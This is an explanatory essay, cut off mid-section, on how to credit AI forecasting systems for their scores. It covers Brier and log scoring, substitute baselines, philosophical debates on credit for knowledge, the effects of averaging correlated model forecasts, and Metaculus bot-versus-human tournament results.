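# Crediting AI systems for results that averaging, selection, arbitrage or test design could explain

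## Scores, baselines and the parts of an AI system

Developers and researchers judge AI systems by their scores on tests, in tournaments and on markets. A high score can come from skill at the task or from something that would have raised almost any system's score, such as easy questions or a market price supplied with the question. Attribution means deciding how much of a result to credit to the system itself. Much of the evidence on attribution comes from forecasting, where AI systems assign probabilities to future events and anyone can check the answers later.

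In an invented example, a company asks its forecasting system 200 questions of the form "Will this government minister leave office before the end of the quarter?" The system gives ten ministers a 30% chance of leaving, and three of them leave. It gives the other 190 a 4% chance, and seven of them leave. On a common measure of error, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time earns 0.25, the system scores 0.044. The company correctly announces that its system removes 82% of the error of guessing 50%. But someone who knows only that about one minister in twenty leaves in a given quarter could answer 5% to all 200 questions and score 0.0475, which removes 81% of that error.

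### Scoring a probability

The measure in the example is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for grading weather forecasts. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score on one question is (p − y)². The Brier score is the average over all the questions, and lower is better. Say a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that does not, and 60% to another that does not. The errors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, their squares are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.163. (Brier's own version added up the squares for both outcomes, Yes and No, so scores in some papers run up to 2 and need halving.)

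A little algebra explains why the minister questions were so generous. Suppose the true probability of an event is q and the forecaster answers p. The score will be (p − 1)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, and the long-run average of that comes to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's own error. It is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters score best on average by stating their honest probability. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The first term depends only on the event, and it counts toward the score even of a forecaster who knows the exact probability. It is 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance.

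The first term is often much larger than the second. Hoessly (2025) calculates in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a forecast ten percentage points off adds 0.01 to the score on average. Raising the event's true probability from 10% to 20% adds 0.07, even if the forecast is exactly right both times. Hoessly also ran simulations based on US health survey data. A forecaster who gave each person's true probability of smoking typically scored 0.168. A forecaster whose estimates for osteoporosis were all ten points too high typically got a much better score, 0.064, because only about 7% of the people had the condition and most cases were easy to predict. Scores on different sets of questions are therefore a poor guide to who forecasts better.

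The same thing distorts an average score over a mixed set of questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about coin flips and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips, and scores 0.125 overall (lower is better). Another has no insight into the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15. This forecaster ranks first with an overall score of about 0.10, although the other forecaster would be more useful to anyone who wants forecasts of rare disasters.

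### Skill scores and relative scores

One remedy is to divide out the difficulty. A skill score compares the system with a reference forecast on the same questions:

skill score = 1 − (system's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score)

A skill score of 0 means the system did no better than the reference, 1 means it was perfect, and a negative score means it did worse. For the minister system, the skill score is 1 − 0.0442/0.25, or 0.82, with "always 50%" as the reference, and 1 − 0.0442/0.0475, or 0.07, with "always 5%". Both scores are correct, and they differ only because the references differ. The second reference is slightly too strict, since nobody knew beforehand that exactly 5% of the ministers would leave. A fairer reference would use the departure rate from earlier years.

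The 50% reference is common all the same. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, use it to interpret scores on ForecastBench, their public test of AI forecasting: they report how much of the distance from 0.25 down to 0 a forecaster has covered. ForecastBench now publishes its main results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always answering 50% earns 50% on the index. It is easier on the eye than a squared error, but it is not the percentage of questions answered correctly, and it does nothing about easy questions. The minister system would get 79% and the flat 5% rule 78%. (The post introducing the index described it as strictly proper. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, conceded after a reader's comment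 that this was an error, though one that leaves the rankings alone.)

Another remedy is to score forecasters against each other. Metaculus, a website where people and bots submit probabilities, starts from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score as 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's on the same question. If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happens, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

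A head-to-head score is the same calculation for two participants, who may be individuals or teams. If A gave 80% and B gave 60% and the answer is Yes, A's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +29. If the answer is No, the relevant probabilities are 20% and 40%, and A gets −69. Logarithmic scoring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one point if the forecaster is right and loses 230 if wrong, so a single mistake can substantially lower a whole season's average.

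Relative scores mostly correct for question difficulty, because everyone faced the same question, but they depend on the strength of the other forecasters. The same forecasts earn more in a weak field than in a strong one, so a peer score of 15 among bots is not equivalent to a 15 among Metaculus's human users. Metaculus uses the term "skill score" differently. On its leaderboard of AI models, it is a rating built from head-to-head comparisons, with zero set arbitrarily at the level of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

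### Where the evidence comes from

Metaculus has collected more than three million predictions over about twelve years. Its AI programme, FutureEval, has three parts: a leaderboard that runs each major model with one fixed prompt, open tournaments for forecasting bots with prize money, and human baselines. The baselines come partly from Pros, forecasters whom Metaculus picks for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Pros answer about 100 of the questions in each main tournament, and the bots cannot see their forecasts.

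The organisers of ForecastBench pose 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms, for instance whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling templates from databases, for instance whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people chosen for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Because entrants often answer different questions, the organisers adjust each score for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found in the benchmark's code that the main leaderboard measures a market question's difficulty by the squared error of the market price, so the market half is in effect a comparison with the market.

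Kalshi and Polymarket are exchanges where people trade, for real money, contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 62 cents works as a forecast of roughly 62%. Traders aim for profit, which is different from accuracy. The mix of questions also reflects what people like to bet on. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sports results.

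Some leaderboards rank AI models by human votes, and Chatbot Arena became the best known of these. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns many of these votes into a rating for each AI model. This rating is also a relative score, and it measures what visitors prefer on the requests they happen to bring.

An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, for example by running commands or browsing the web. In an agent benchmark, the agent attempts a job, such as fixing a software bug, and a program then checks the outcome, often by running tests. Automatic grading makes it easy to test thousands of attempts, but any attempt that passes the check counts as a success, whether or not the agent did the job.

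### Base model, scaffold and system

Leaderboards tend to list entries under the name of an AI model, but the entry tested nearly always includes more than the model. The base model is the trained language model without added tools, search or control code. (Developers also use the term differently, for a model that has not yet had the training that makes it an assistant.) The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it prompts, tools and search, runs it repeatedly and combines the outputs. The system is the base model and scaffold together, as tested.

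Even a simple entry has a lot of scaffolding around the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, a report on its early 2026 bot tournament, describes the in-house bots that serve as its simple baseline. Each bot generally searches for recent news, puts the findings into a prompt of about 30 lines, asks the model for a forecast five times and submits a combination of the five. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. So the search, the advice and the combining of five forecasts all contribute to a score listed under a model's name, such as GPT-5.1.

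The tournament's winner, GreeneiBot2, is at the other end. Its maker says it runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question, calls models from more than one source and combines multiple runs. Its score measures how well all these parts work together.

Researchers can separate the parts by holding one fixed and changing the other. Metaculus ran 65 in-house bots with the same prompt and mostly different models, so gaps between bots that share a search service mainly reflect the models. It also ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, so gaps between those bots reflect the search. ForecastBench similarly has a Baseline leaderboard for models without tools or scaffolding and a Tournament leaderboard that allows any enhancement. Tournament prompts for market questions also include the market's current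 forecast, so the two leaderboards differ in the information supplied as well as in the scaffold.

### How much could be luck

Any set of questions is a sample. With a different set of 200 ministers, the company's system and the flat 5% rule would both have scored somewhat differently. The standard error measures how far an average typically falls from its long-run value, which is the value it would approach as more questions were added. Researchers estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results, which is their typical spread, by the square root of the number of questions. A 95% confidence interval runs from about two standard errors below the average to two above. If researchers repeated the exercise many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of these intervals would contain the long-run value.

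Two forecasters who answer the same questions should be compared by averaging the difference between their scores on each question. For the ministers, the flat rule's squared error exceeds the system's by 0.0033 on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 0.053, which gives a standard error of 0.053/√200, or 0.0038, and a 95% interval from about −0.004 to +0.011. The interval includes zero, so these 200 questions are compatible with a system that predicts no better than the flat 5% rule, as well as with one that is modestly better. The system's whole lead comes from three ministers who left after it gave them a 30% chance of leaving; without them the flat rule would be ahead. Because the result depends on so few cases, the interval is only a rough guide.

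Chance can affect scores considerably when a sample has only a few hundred questions. In Hoessly's simulations, a perfect forecaster facing events of every probability from 0 to 100% had a typical Brier score of 0.167. The middle 95% of scores ran from 0.144 to 0.190 with 300 questions, and from 0.154 to 0.179 with 1,000. Halving the width of this range takes four times as many questions.

These calculations assume that the questions resolve independently, but real ones often don't. If ten of the ministers sit in one cabinet and the government falls, the ten outcomes are closer to one event than to ten, so the interval should be wider than the formula gives. Metaculus adjusts the weight of some related questions for this reason. A larger sample does not fix a weak baseline. With 20,000 ministers and the same pattern of results, the company could state its 82% very precisely, but the flat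 rule would still get 81%.

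## What it means to credit a system with a result

The flat 5% rule made a good comparison for the minister system because it uses no information about any particular minister. The substitution test extends this idea to other results by replacing the system with something simple, leaving everything else unchanged, and measuring how much of the result remains. The replacement's score is the substitute baseline, and the system gets credit for what it adds to that.

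### The substitution test

Written out as an argument, the test rests on five premises and a conclusion:

1. A score has several causes: the system's ability, the ease of the task, the information and tries that the testers allow, and luck.
2. Some of these causes are generic mechanisms, meaning procedures or circumstances that would raise the score of almost any reasonable system put in the same place.
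3. A simple substitute that lacks the ability in question, but has the same inputs, tries and budget, benefits from the same generic mechanisms.
4. So nobody needs the ability to reach the substitute's score, and reaching it is no evidence of the ability.
5. If the system beats the substitute by more than luck would explain, something particular to the system made the difference.
6. A result therefore counts for the system to the extent that the substitute would not have got it.

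Giving the substitute the same inputs, tries and budget as the system can change the comparison a great deal. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options per question and allows three tries, and a question counts as solved if any try is right. A guesser that never repeats an answer solves 75% of the questions on average. A system that solves 80% is barely ahead of that guesser, but looks impressive next to one that gets a single try and solves 25%. If the system reads news articles before answering, the substitute should have them too. If the system sees a market price, the substitute can simply copy it.

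Premises 3 and 5 are the most likely to fail. Averaging ten forecasts helps most forecasters because their random errors partly cancel, but ten copies of the flat 5% rule still average 5%. So when a system's score might come from averaging, the flat rule is the wrong substitute, and an ordinary older model, run ten times and averaged in the same way, would be better. Premise 5 establishes that something in the system made a difference, but that may not be the ability the test is named after.

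A system deserves credit for how much better it does than the substitute, so a low score can deserve more credit than a high one. An agent that completes 20% of a set of tasks, where the substitute completes none, deserves more credit than one that completes 90% where the substitute completes 88%. In *Review of Achieving Knowledge*, Turri makes the related point that people can have a real ability and still fail most of the time. The baseball player Derek Jeter failed to get a hit most times he batted, and a doctor with real ability might correctly diagnose an illness only one time in five.

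### Archers, visitors and luck

Philosophers have argued for decades about the similar question of when a person deserves credit for being right. Much of the argument takes place in virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge through the knower's abilities. Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. Suppose one gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course and a second blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit, but it isn't apt, because the wind brought it to the target. Sosa thinks that a person likewise knows something when their belief is true because of their competence.

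Sosa's account and the substitution test usually agree, but Sosa's account depends on how a particular hit came about, while the test depends on what would have happened if somebody else had taken the shot. Sosa also imagines a man who draws a large circle in the sand by his feet and shoots it. The hit may well come from what marksmanship he has, but almost anyone would have hit that circle, so he gets no credit under the substitution test. This seems right if the aim is to find out how well he shoots, since the hit is no evidence that he could manage anything harder.

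The wind-blown arrow causes the opposite problem. It hit a distant target that a beginner would probably have missed, so a comparison based on that one shot favours the archer even though the wind carried the arrow there. Only repetition fixes this, because over a hundred shots the wind will not keep blowing arrows onto the target, and the archer's real level will show. For the same reason, a bot that correctly called one surprising election has not yet demonstrated much.

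John Greco, another leading defender of this approach, starts from the fact that every success has many causes. A review of his 2010 book *Achieving Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a dropped candle that burns a house down. The fire also requires oxygen in the air and a house not made entirely of brick, but people still pick out the candle as the cause. On Greco's view, a person knows something when their ability stands out enough in the explanation of why they believe the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* uses the term "credit thesis" for the general claim that people know only what they deserve credit for believing.

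Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to the view that knowledge requires deserving credit for a true belief concerns a visitor to Chicago. Morris arrives at the train station and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, tells him that it is two blocks east. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, argues that Morris now knows where the tower is, but that the passer-by's familiarity with Chicago explains why he is right. If Morris had asked someone who always confuses the Sears Tower with the John Hancock building, he would have behaved the same way and got the wrong answer. Lackey is in effect running a substitution test on the passer-by. Replacing Morris with any other sober adult would not change the result.

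Defenders of the credit thesis have answered in several ways. Wayne Riggs doubts that Morris knows at all, because he believed whatever a random stranger told him. Greco replies that people can share credit, and that Morris deserves some for being able to tell good testimony from bad. Sosa compares him to a quarterback, who gets partial credit for a touchdown that the whole team made possible. Lackey replies to Sosa that Morris is more like a quarterback who knows not to throw the ball to the other team or into the crowd, but has no idea whether the teammate who catches it is well placed.

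Lackey also thinks that any standard lenient enough to give Morris credit will be too lenient in other cases. Her example is Fiona, who drives through an area where farmers have put up dozens of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. Fiona's good eyesight explains her true belief much better than Morris's efforts explain his. Yet many philosophers say that Fiona doesn't know she is looking at a barn, because she could easily have been wrong.

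Readers can accept or reject Lackey's conclusion that knowledge does not require credit and still agree that Morris contributed very little, which is the useful point for judging AI systems. Even Sosa calls credit of this kind "partial at best". A system that repeats a market price is in Morris's position. Its answer may be excellent, and people may be right to rely on it, but it is weak evidence of the system's own ability to forecast.

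Turri reports that Greco responds to Fiona's case by saying that abilities are relative to an environment, and that nobody in Fiona's position has the ability to spot barns by eye in an area full of fakes. If that is right, an AI system can also have an ability on one test and lack it on another that looks much the same.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a creature knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply this distinction to machines.

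A machine can perform well on a test without the competence that the test is meant to measure. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes an image classifier that identified malignant skin cancers in photographs. Researchers found that it was using the presence of a ruler as an important cue, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. Premise 5 of the substitution test can mislead in such a case, because the classifier would easily have beaten a substitute that guessed at random. A substitute that answered "malignant" whenever it detected a ruler would have exposed the problem, but someone would first have had to suspect that rulers mattered.

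Firestone is mostly concerned with the reverse error, where a creature has the competence but fails to show it. For example, babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect things to fall. They may drop the toys simply because they have poor control of their hands.

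In an older case, image-recognition networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", which looked very unlike human vision. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance. Firestone advises equalising such constraints before drawing conclusions, just as a substitute should get the same inputs and number of tries. A difference that remains is more likely to be real. For example, researchers who suspected that chimpanzees only lacked the right vocal tract for speech taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language, and Nim still failed to learn its grammar.

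The substitution test guards against giving a system too much credit, but because it measures performance, it can still lead testers to give too little. A system that only matches the substitute may have the ability but be held back by a clumsy answer format or a poor scaffold. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's incidental demands can hide what AI models can do. If a system fails the test, its result is not evidence of the ability, but testers would also have to rule out such obstacles to conclude that the ability is missing.

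### Four objections

One objection is that choosing the right mechanism is itself a skill. Sosa contrasts an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when their turn comes, with a hunter, who can decide which shots are worth taking. A hunter's best shots succeed partly because the hunter chose them well. Lackey similarly allows that someone who investigates the leading historians of the Second World War before deciding whom to believe, unlike Morris, deserves some credit for the resulting belief.

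A test can measure a system's skill in choosing by comparing it with a substitute that has the same options and picks between them by a simple rule. Suppose a system decides, question by question, whether to submit the historical rate or a forecast based on its own research. Always submitting the historical rate would give a Brier score of 0.16, and always submitting the research forecast would give 0.17. If the system scores 0.14, its choices have improved on the better fixed rule by 0.02, and it deserves credit for that. But if a developer decides that the system will average ten runs on every question, the system didn't make that choice. The decision may have been clever, but it was the developer's, and anyone who hears about it can do the same.

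People also average, copy and search, and nobody thinks less of a doctor for consulting a colleague. Riggs points out that hardly anyone achieves anything entirely through their own powers. Marking a machine down for doing the same can therefore look like a double standard. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a similar bias, "anthropofabulation", in which nonhumans are scored against an inflated picture of human ability. Buckner complains that researchers have been much more sceptical about the machine's side of such comparisons than about the human side.

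The best reply is to apply the test to people as well. A television pundit who reads out the betting odds gets no credit for foresight either. People and machines should have the same help when they are compared. A system that averages ten runs should be compared with the average of ten people rather than one person working alone. Sometimes the machine has the unfair advantage. Firestone notes that game-playing programs have beaten expert players while seeing the whole map at once and reacting faster than any human could. Buckner's complaint is still a good reason to check how researchers chose and scored the human group.

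A more worrying objection is that critics can keep demanding a stronger substitute, first a flat rule, then one that uses the news, then last year's best model, until there is nothing left to credit. Understanding how a machine does something also tends to make it look less like an ability. Accurate long multiplication, once a valuable skill in a clerk, now seems like something any gadget can do.

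A mechanism is generic only if it would also help almost any other system in the same place. Explaining an ability does not make it generic. Sosa credits a bridge with withstanding a storm if it did so because of its own condition and construction, and engineers can explain those in detail. A chess program's search through millions of positions is also easy to explain, but adding such a search to a program that moves at random would turn it into a different chess player. The substitute has to lack the ability under test. Last year's best model is a good substitute for testing whether this year's model is better, but not for testing whether AI can forecast at all. Testers should also name the substitute before they see the results.

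Part of the objection still holds. As good models become cheap, the simple baseline that anyone could use improves, so a result that stood out three years ago may not stand out now, even though the old system can still do everything it could then. Testers should therefore publish the system's raw score and the date of the baseline, along with the gap between the system and the baseline.

Finally, many users care about the result and not where it came from. The point goes back at least to Plato, who observed that a true belief about the way to Larissa will get a traveller there as well as knowledge would. Similarly, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine (summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

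This seems right for a cup that is already on the table. But people who buy a coffee machine are paying for the cups it will make later, so they need to know whether the good one was typical. They should also want to know whether a much cheaper machine would have done as well. How a system reached a result matters less when the concern is the harm someone could do with the system, since a dangerous result is a risk either way.

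Wanting reliable results can conflict with wanting to give credit. Gardiner's *Virtue Epistemology and Explanatory Salience* describes a mathematician, Maud, who works alone for months on a difficult proof. Once her colleagues have checked it, everyone has more reason to believe it, but Maud's ability explains less of why they are right to believe it. More checking helps people who need the theorem, but someone thinking of hiring Maud needs to know what she did before her colleagues got involved.

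### Credit depends on the question

The buyer of a coffee machine, the user of a theorem and Maud's future employer all want different information, so a single measure of credit is unlikely to suit them all. Greco makes a similar point about causes in general. After a road accident, a traffic officer may blame the driver's speed and a road planner may blame the design of the road, and both can be right, because each concentrates on what they can control.

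Gardiner doubts that this flexible notion can define knowledge. In one of her counterexamples, an average student named Martin works out 13 × 13 on a calculator. Martin clearly knows the answer, although his abilities hardly stand out in the explanation of how he got it. This is a problem for Greco's account of knowledge, but not for an account of credit. The correct answer gives a teacher no evidence that Martin can multiply, but it gives an employer quite good evidence that he can produce correct figures with a calculator.

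The same thing happens with AI systems. Suppose a shipping company has a system that forecasts port strikes and new tariffs. It searches the news, runs a recently released model ten times and averages the answers. The company tests the system on 500 questions and compares its results with those of two altered versions and a flat rule based on how often such events happened in earlier years.

| Version | Brier score (lower is better) |
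|---|---|
| Full system | 0.150 |
| Full system, but with last year's model | 0.155 |
| Full system, but without the news search | 0.190 |
| Flat rule | 0.200 |

A manager who has to reroute ships next week needs to know what the system can do today. The news search will still be available next week, so the manager has no reason to discount its contribution. The relevant comparison is between the system's error of 0.150 and the flat rule's 0.200, a reduction of a quarter.

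An engineer deciding which part to improve should use the same table to compare the effect of each change. Replacing last year's model improved the score by only 0.005, which could be chance, while removing the search made it worse by 0.040. Parts of a system can affect each other, so these figures are not exact shares of the credit. But if the new model costs ten times as much to run, the engineer would probably do better to go back to the old one and spend the savings on search.

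Then someone suggests using the system to forecast delays in the company's own building projects, which no newspaper covers. The search will find almost nothing, so the third row of the table, which shows results without news, is a better guide than the first. There the system beat the flat rule by only 0.010, on questions about strikes and tariffs rather than building delays. The company would need to test it on past building projects before relying on it for new ones.

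## Averaging and recalibrating forecasts

The shipping company's system runs its model ten times and averages the answers, but the company never tested a version that ran the model only once. So the company doesn't know how much of the system's accuracy comes from averaging. Averaging helps most sets of forecasts, whoever made them, and a little algebra gives the exact gain.

### Why an average beats its typical member

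Suppose several forecasters give probabilities for the same event. Let p be one forecaster's probability, m the average of all of them, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

p − y = (p − m) + (m − y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives (p − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(p − m)(m − y). In the average over all the forecasters, the last term disappears, because the gaps between the forecasts and their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

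(m − y)² = average of (p − y)² − average of (p − m)²

So the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the spread of their forecasts.

Suppose three forecasters give probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.1167. The forecasts are 0.2, 0 and 0.2 away from their mean of 0.7, so their variance is 0.0267. The squared error of the mean forecast is 0.1167 − 0.0267, or 0.09. This is lower than the average error from picking one of the three at random, but much higher than the 0.01 of the forecaster who said 0.9. Someone who knew beforehand which forecaster was best on this question would have done better to use that forecast alone.

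Over many questions, the average of several forecasters' predictions can score better than any one of the forecasters, provided that they make their errors on different questions. Suppose one forecaster gives two events probabilities of 90% and 50%, another gives them 50% and 90%, and both events happen. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.13. Their average forecast is 70% for both events, which gives a better score of 0.09.

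The identity makes no assumption about skill. More disagreement does not by itself make a team more accurate because, as Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, nobody can change the spread without changing the members' errors. If the forecaster who said 0.5 had said 0.1, the spread would have risen to 0.116, but the average squared error would have risen to 0.303, and the team's error would have doubled to 0.188. The guarantee applies only to the mean. Many teams use the median, which protects them against one extreme forecast but can do worse than the average member when most of the team is wrong.

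### Correlated errors

How much averaging can achieve depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose that everyone's errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance s², and that any two forecasters' errors have correlation r. The variance of the average of n forecasts is then the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n², which simplifies to

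s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

More forecasts shrink the second term, but they do nothing to the first.

| Correlation r | Variance left with 10 forecasts | Variance left with unlimited forecasts | Independent forecasts that 10 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28% | 20% | 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 82% | 80% | 1.2 |

The last column is n/(1 + (n − 1)r), a formula that *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

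Language models seem to belong near the bottom of this table. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, averaging the three models' forecasts would cut the squared error by only about 15%. The comparison with people is rough, though. If an error is the forecast minus the outcome, everybody's error includes the outcome's own unpredictability, which averaging can't remove. Two forecasters who both knew the exact probability would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without either having made a mistake.

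Some of the correlation does come from the models' similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models, so averaging better models together may help less. Ten runs of one model should be even more alike. Similarly, averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

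*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the forecasts of COVID-19 cases that many research groups sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Averaging the forecasts improved accuracy by 34%, but it would have improved accuracy by 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. Many of the models fell into a few families whose members had error correlations above 0.95.

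A better way of combining forecasts can improve accuracy, but only to a limited extent. Douven asked 15 language models for probabilities on 94 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, without letting them search for news. The plain mean of the 15 had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A logistic regression that learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions scored 0.241, much better than the mean but only slightly better than always answering 50%. It gave nine of the models negative weights, so it lowered its forecast when one of those nine gave a high probability. No weighting could supply the recent news that all 15 models lacked. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves, for one statistical model of yes-or-no answers, that if the errors are positively correlated, even the best possible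 combining rule leaves some error, however many models are combined.

### Ten Pros against ten bots

The best evidence on how teams of AI forecasters compare with teams of people comes from the contests Metaculus has run since 2024. Metaculus published its method before the first season's questions resolved, because after the results are known, someone can usually find a scoring method that favours either side.

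In spring 2026 the bots answered 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros were not given, and the top ten became the bot team. Because the ranking used separate questions, any luck that helped a bot make the team did not raise the team's score against the Pros. Both teams combined their forecasts the same way, taking the median on yes-or-no questions and averaging the members' distributions on numeric ones.

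| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, meaning that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. The summer interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and it is consistent with either side being several points better.

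The jump between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. Averaging is also an unlikely explanation, since Metaculus had combined the bots' forecasts in the earlier seasons. The bots themselves must have improved, unless the new questions happened to suit them. Wilson and Bash explain that Metaculus changed the mix of question types in Q1 2025 by adding numeric and multiple-choice questions. But between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 the bots improved on every type, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric ones.

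Metaculus also ranked the Pros and the bots as individuals, and the Pros looked considerably stronger in that ranking. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. The ranking adds up points over all questions, which puts bots that skip some at a disadvantage. The bot Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average than six of the Pros but answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Wilson reports that in summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

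In spring, the Pros were clearly ahead of the bots individually but barely ahead as a team. The ten Pros averaged 22.6 peer points per question. Six members of the bot team made the top 20 of the joint ranking and averaged 18.0, and the other four finished lower. The average Pro therefore led the average member of the bot team by at least 4.6 points, while the Pro team led the bot team by only 1.25, so combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more.

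The correlations would suggest the opposite. One likely reason is that the Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so each Pro's forecast already drew on the group's thinking, while the bots worked alone. The bots may also make more of the isolated blunders that a logarithmic score penalizes and that taking the median removes.

Metaculus tried other team sizes on the same spring questions. Against the team of ten Pros, the top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with too much noise to say which size was best. Combining the bots was therefore worth roughly two or three points, much less than the nearly 19 points that the bot team had gained since Q2 2025. (The top bot also averages several runs of its own, so this is not the whole benefit of averaging.)

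Results got worse as teams grew beyond ten bots, and in summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This is mathematically possible because each weak bot can add more to the members' average error than to the spread of their forecasts. In spring the full field also included Metaculus's in-house bots, some of which ran much weaker models. A small team does not always help either. On ForecastGym, another forecasting test, the mean of several models did not beat the best one. Averaging reliably avoids the worst of a group, but it can beat the best member only if others are nearly as good and make different mistakes.

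### Recalibration

The average of several forecasts is often too cautious. Suppose ten forecasters each know a different fact that points towards an event, and each of them says 70%. Someone who knew all ten facts would be much more confident, but the average is still 70%. Forecasts from a single language model also tend to be too close to 50%.

Developers often correct this with Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities away from 50%, or towards it if the forecasts were overconfident. For a forecast of 80% it works like this:

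1. Turn the probability into odds: 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. Take the natural logarithm: ln 4 = 1.386.
3. Multiply by a coefficient, here √3, or about 1.73: 1.386 × 1.73 = 2.40. (Some versions also add a constant.)
4. Undo the logarithm and turn the odds back into a probability: e^2.40 = 11.0, and 11.0/12.0 = 0.917.

The same coefficient turns 60% into 67% and 20% into 8%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Developers can fit the coefficient to past questions with known answers or fix it in advance. Any positive coefficient keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the procedure adds no information about which events are more likely and only changes how far the forecasts are from 50%.

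Whether scaling helps depends on how confident the forecasts should have been. If events that a system puts at 80% actually happen 92% of the time, scaling improves the expected Brier score on them from 0.088 to 0.074. If they happen 80% of the time, scaling worsens the score from 0.160 to 0.174.

In practice, scaling can improve or worsen forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that scaling improved the Brier scores of bots from the first half of 2025 by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying by √3 worsened the score of an averaged forecast from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Scaling is a generic way to improve scores only when forecasters are too cautious to begin with. Judging how confident to be is also part of forecasting well, so a system that gets this right without outside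 correction deserves credit for it.

### Two claims from 2024

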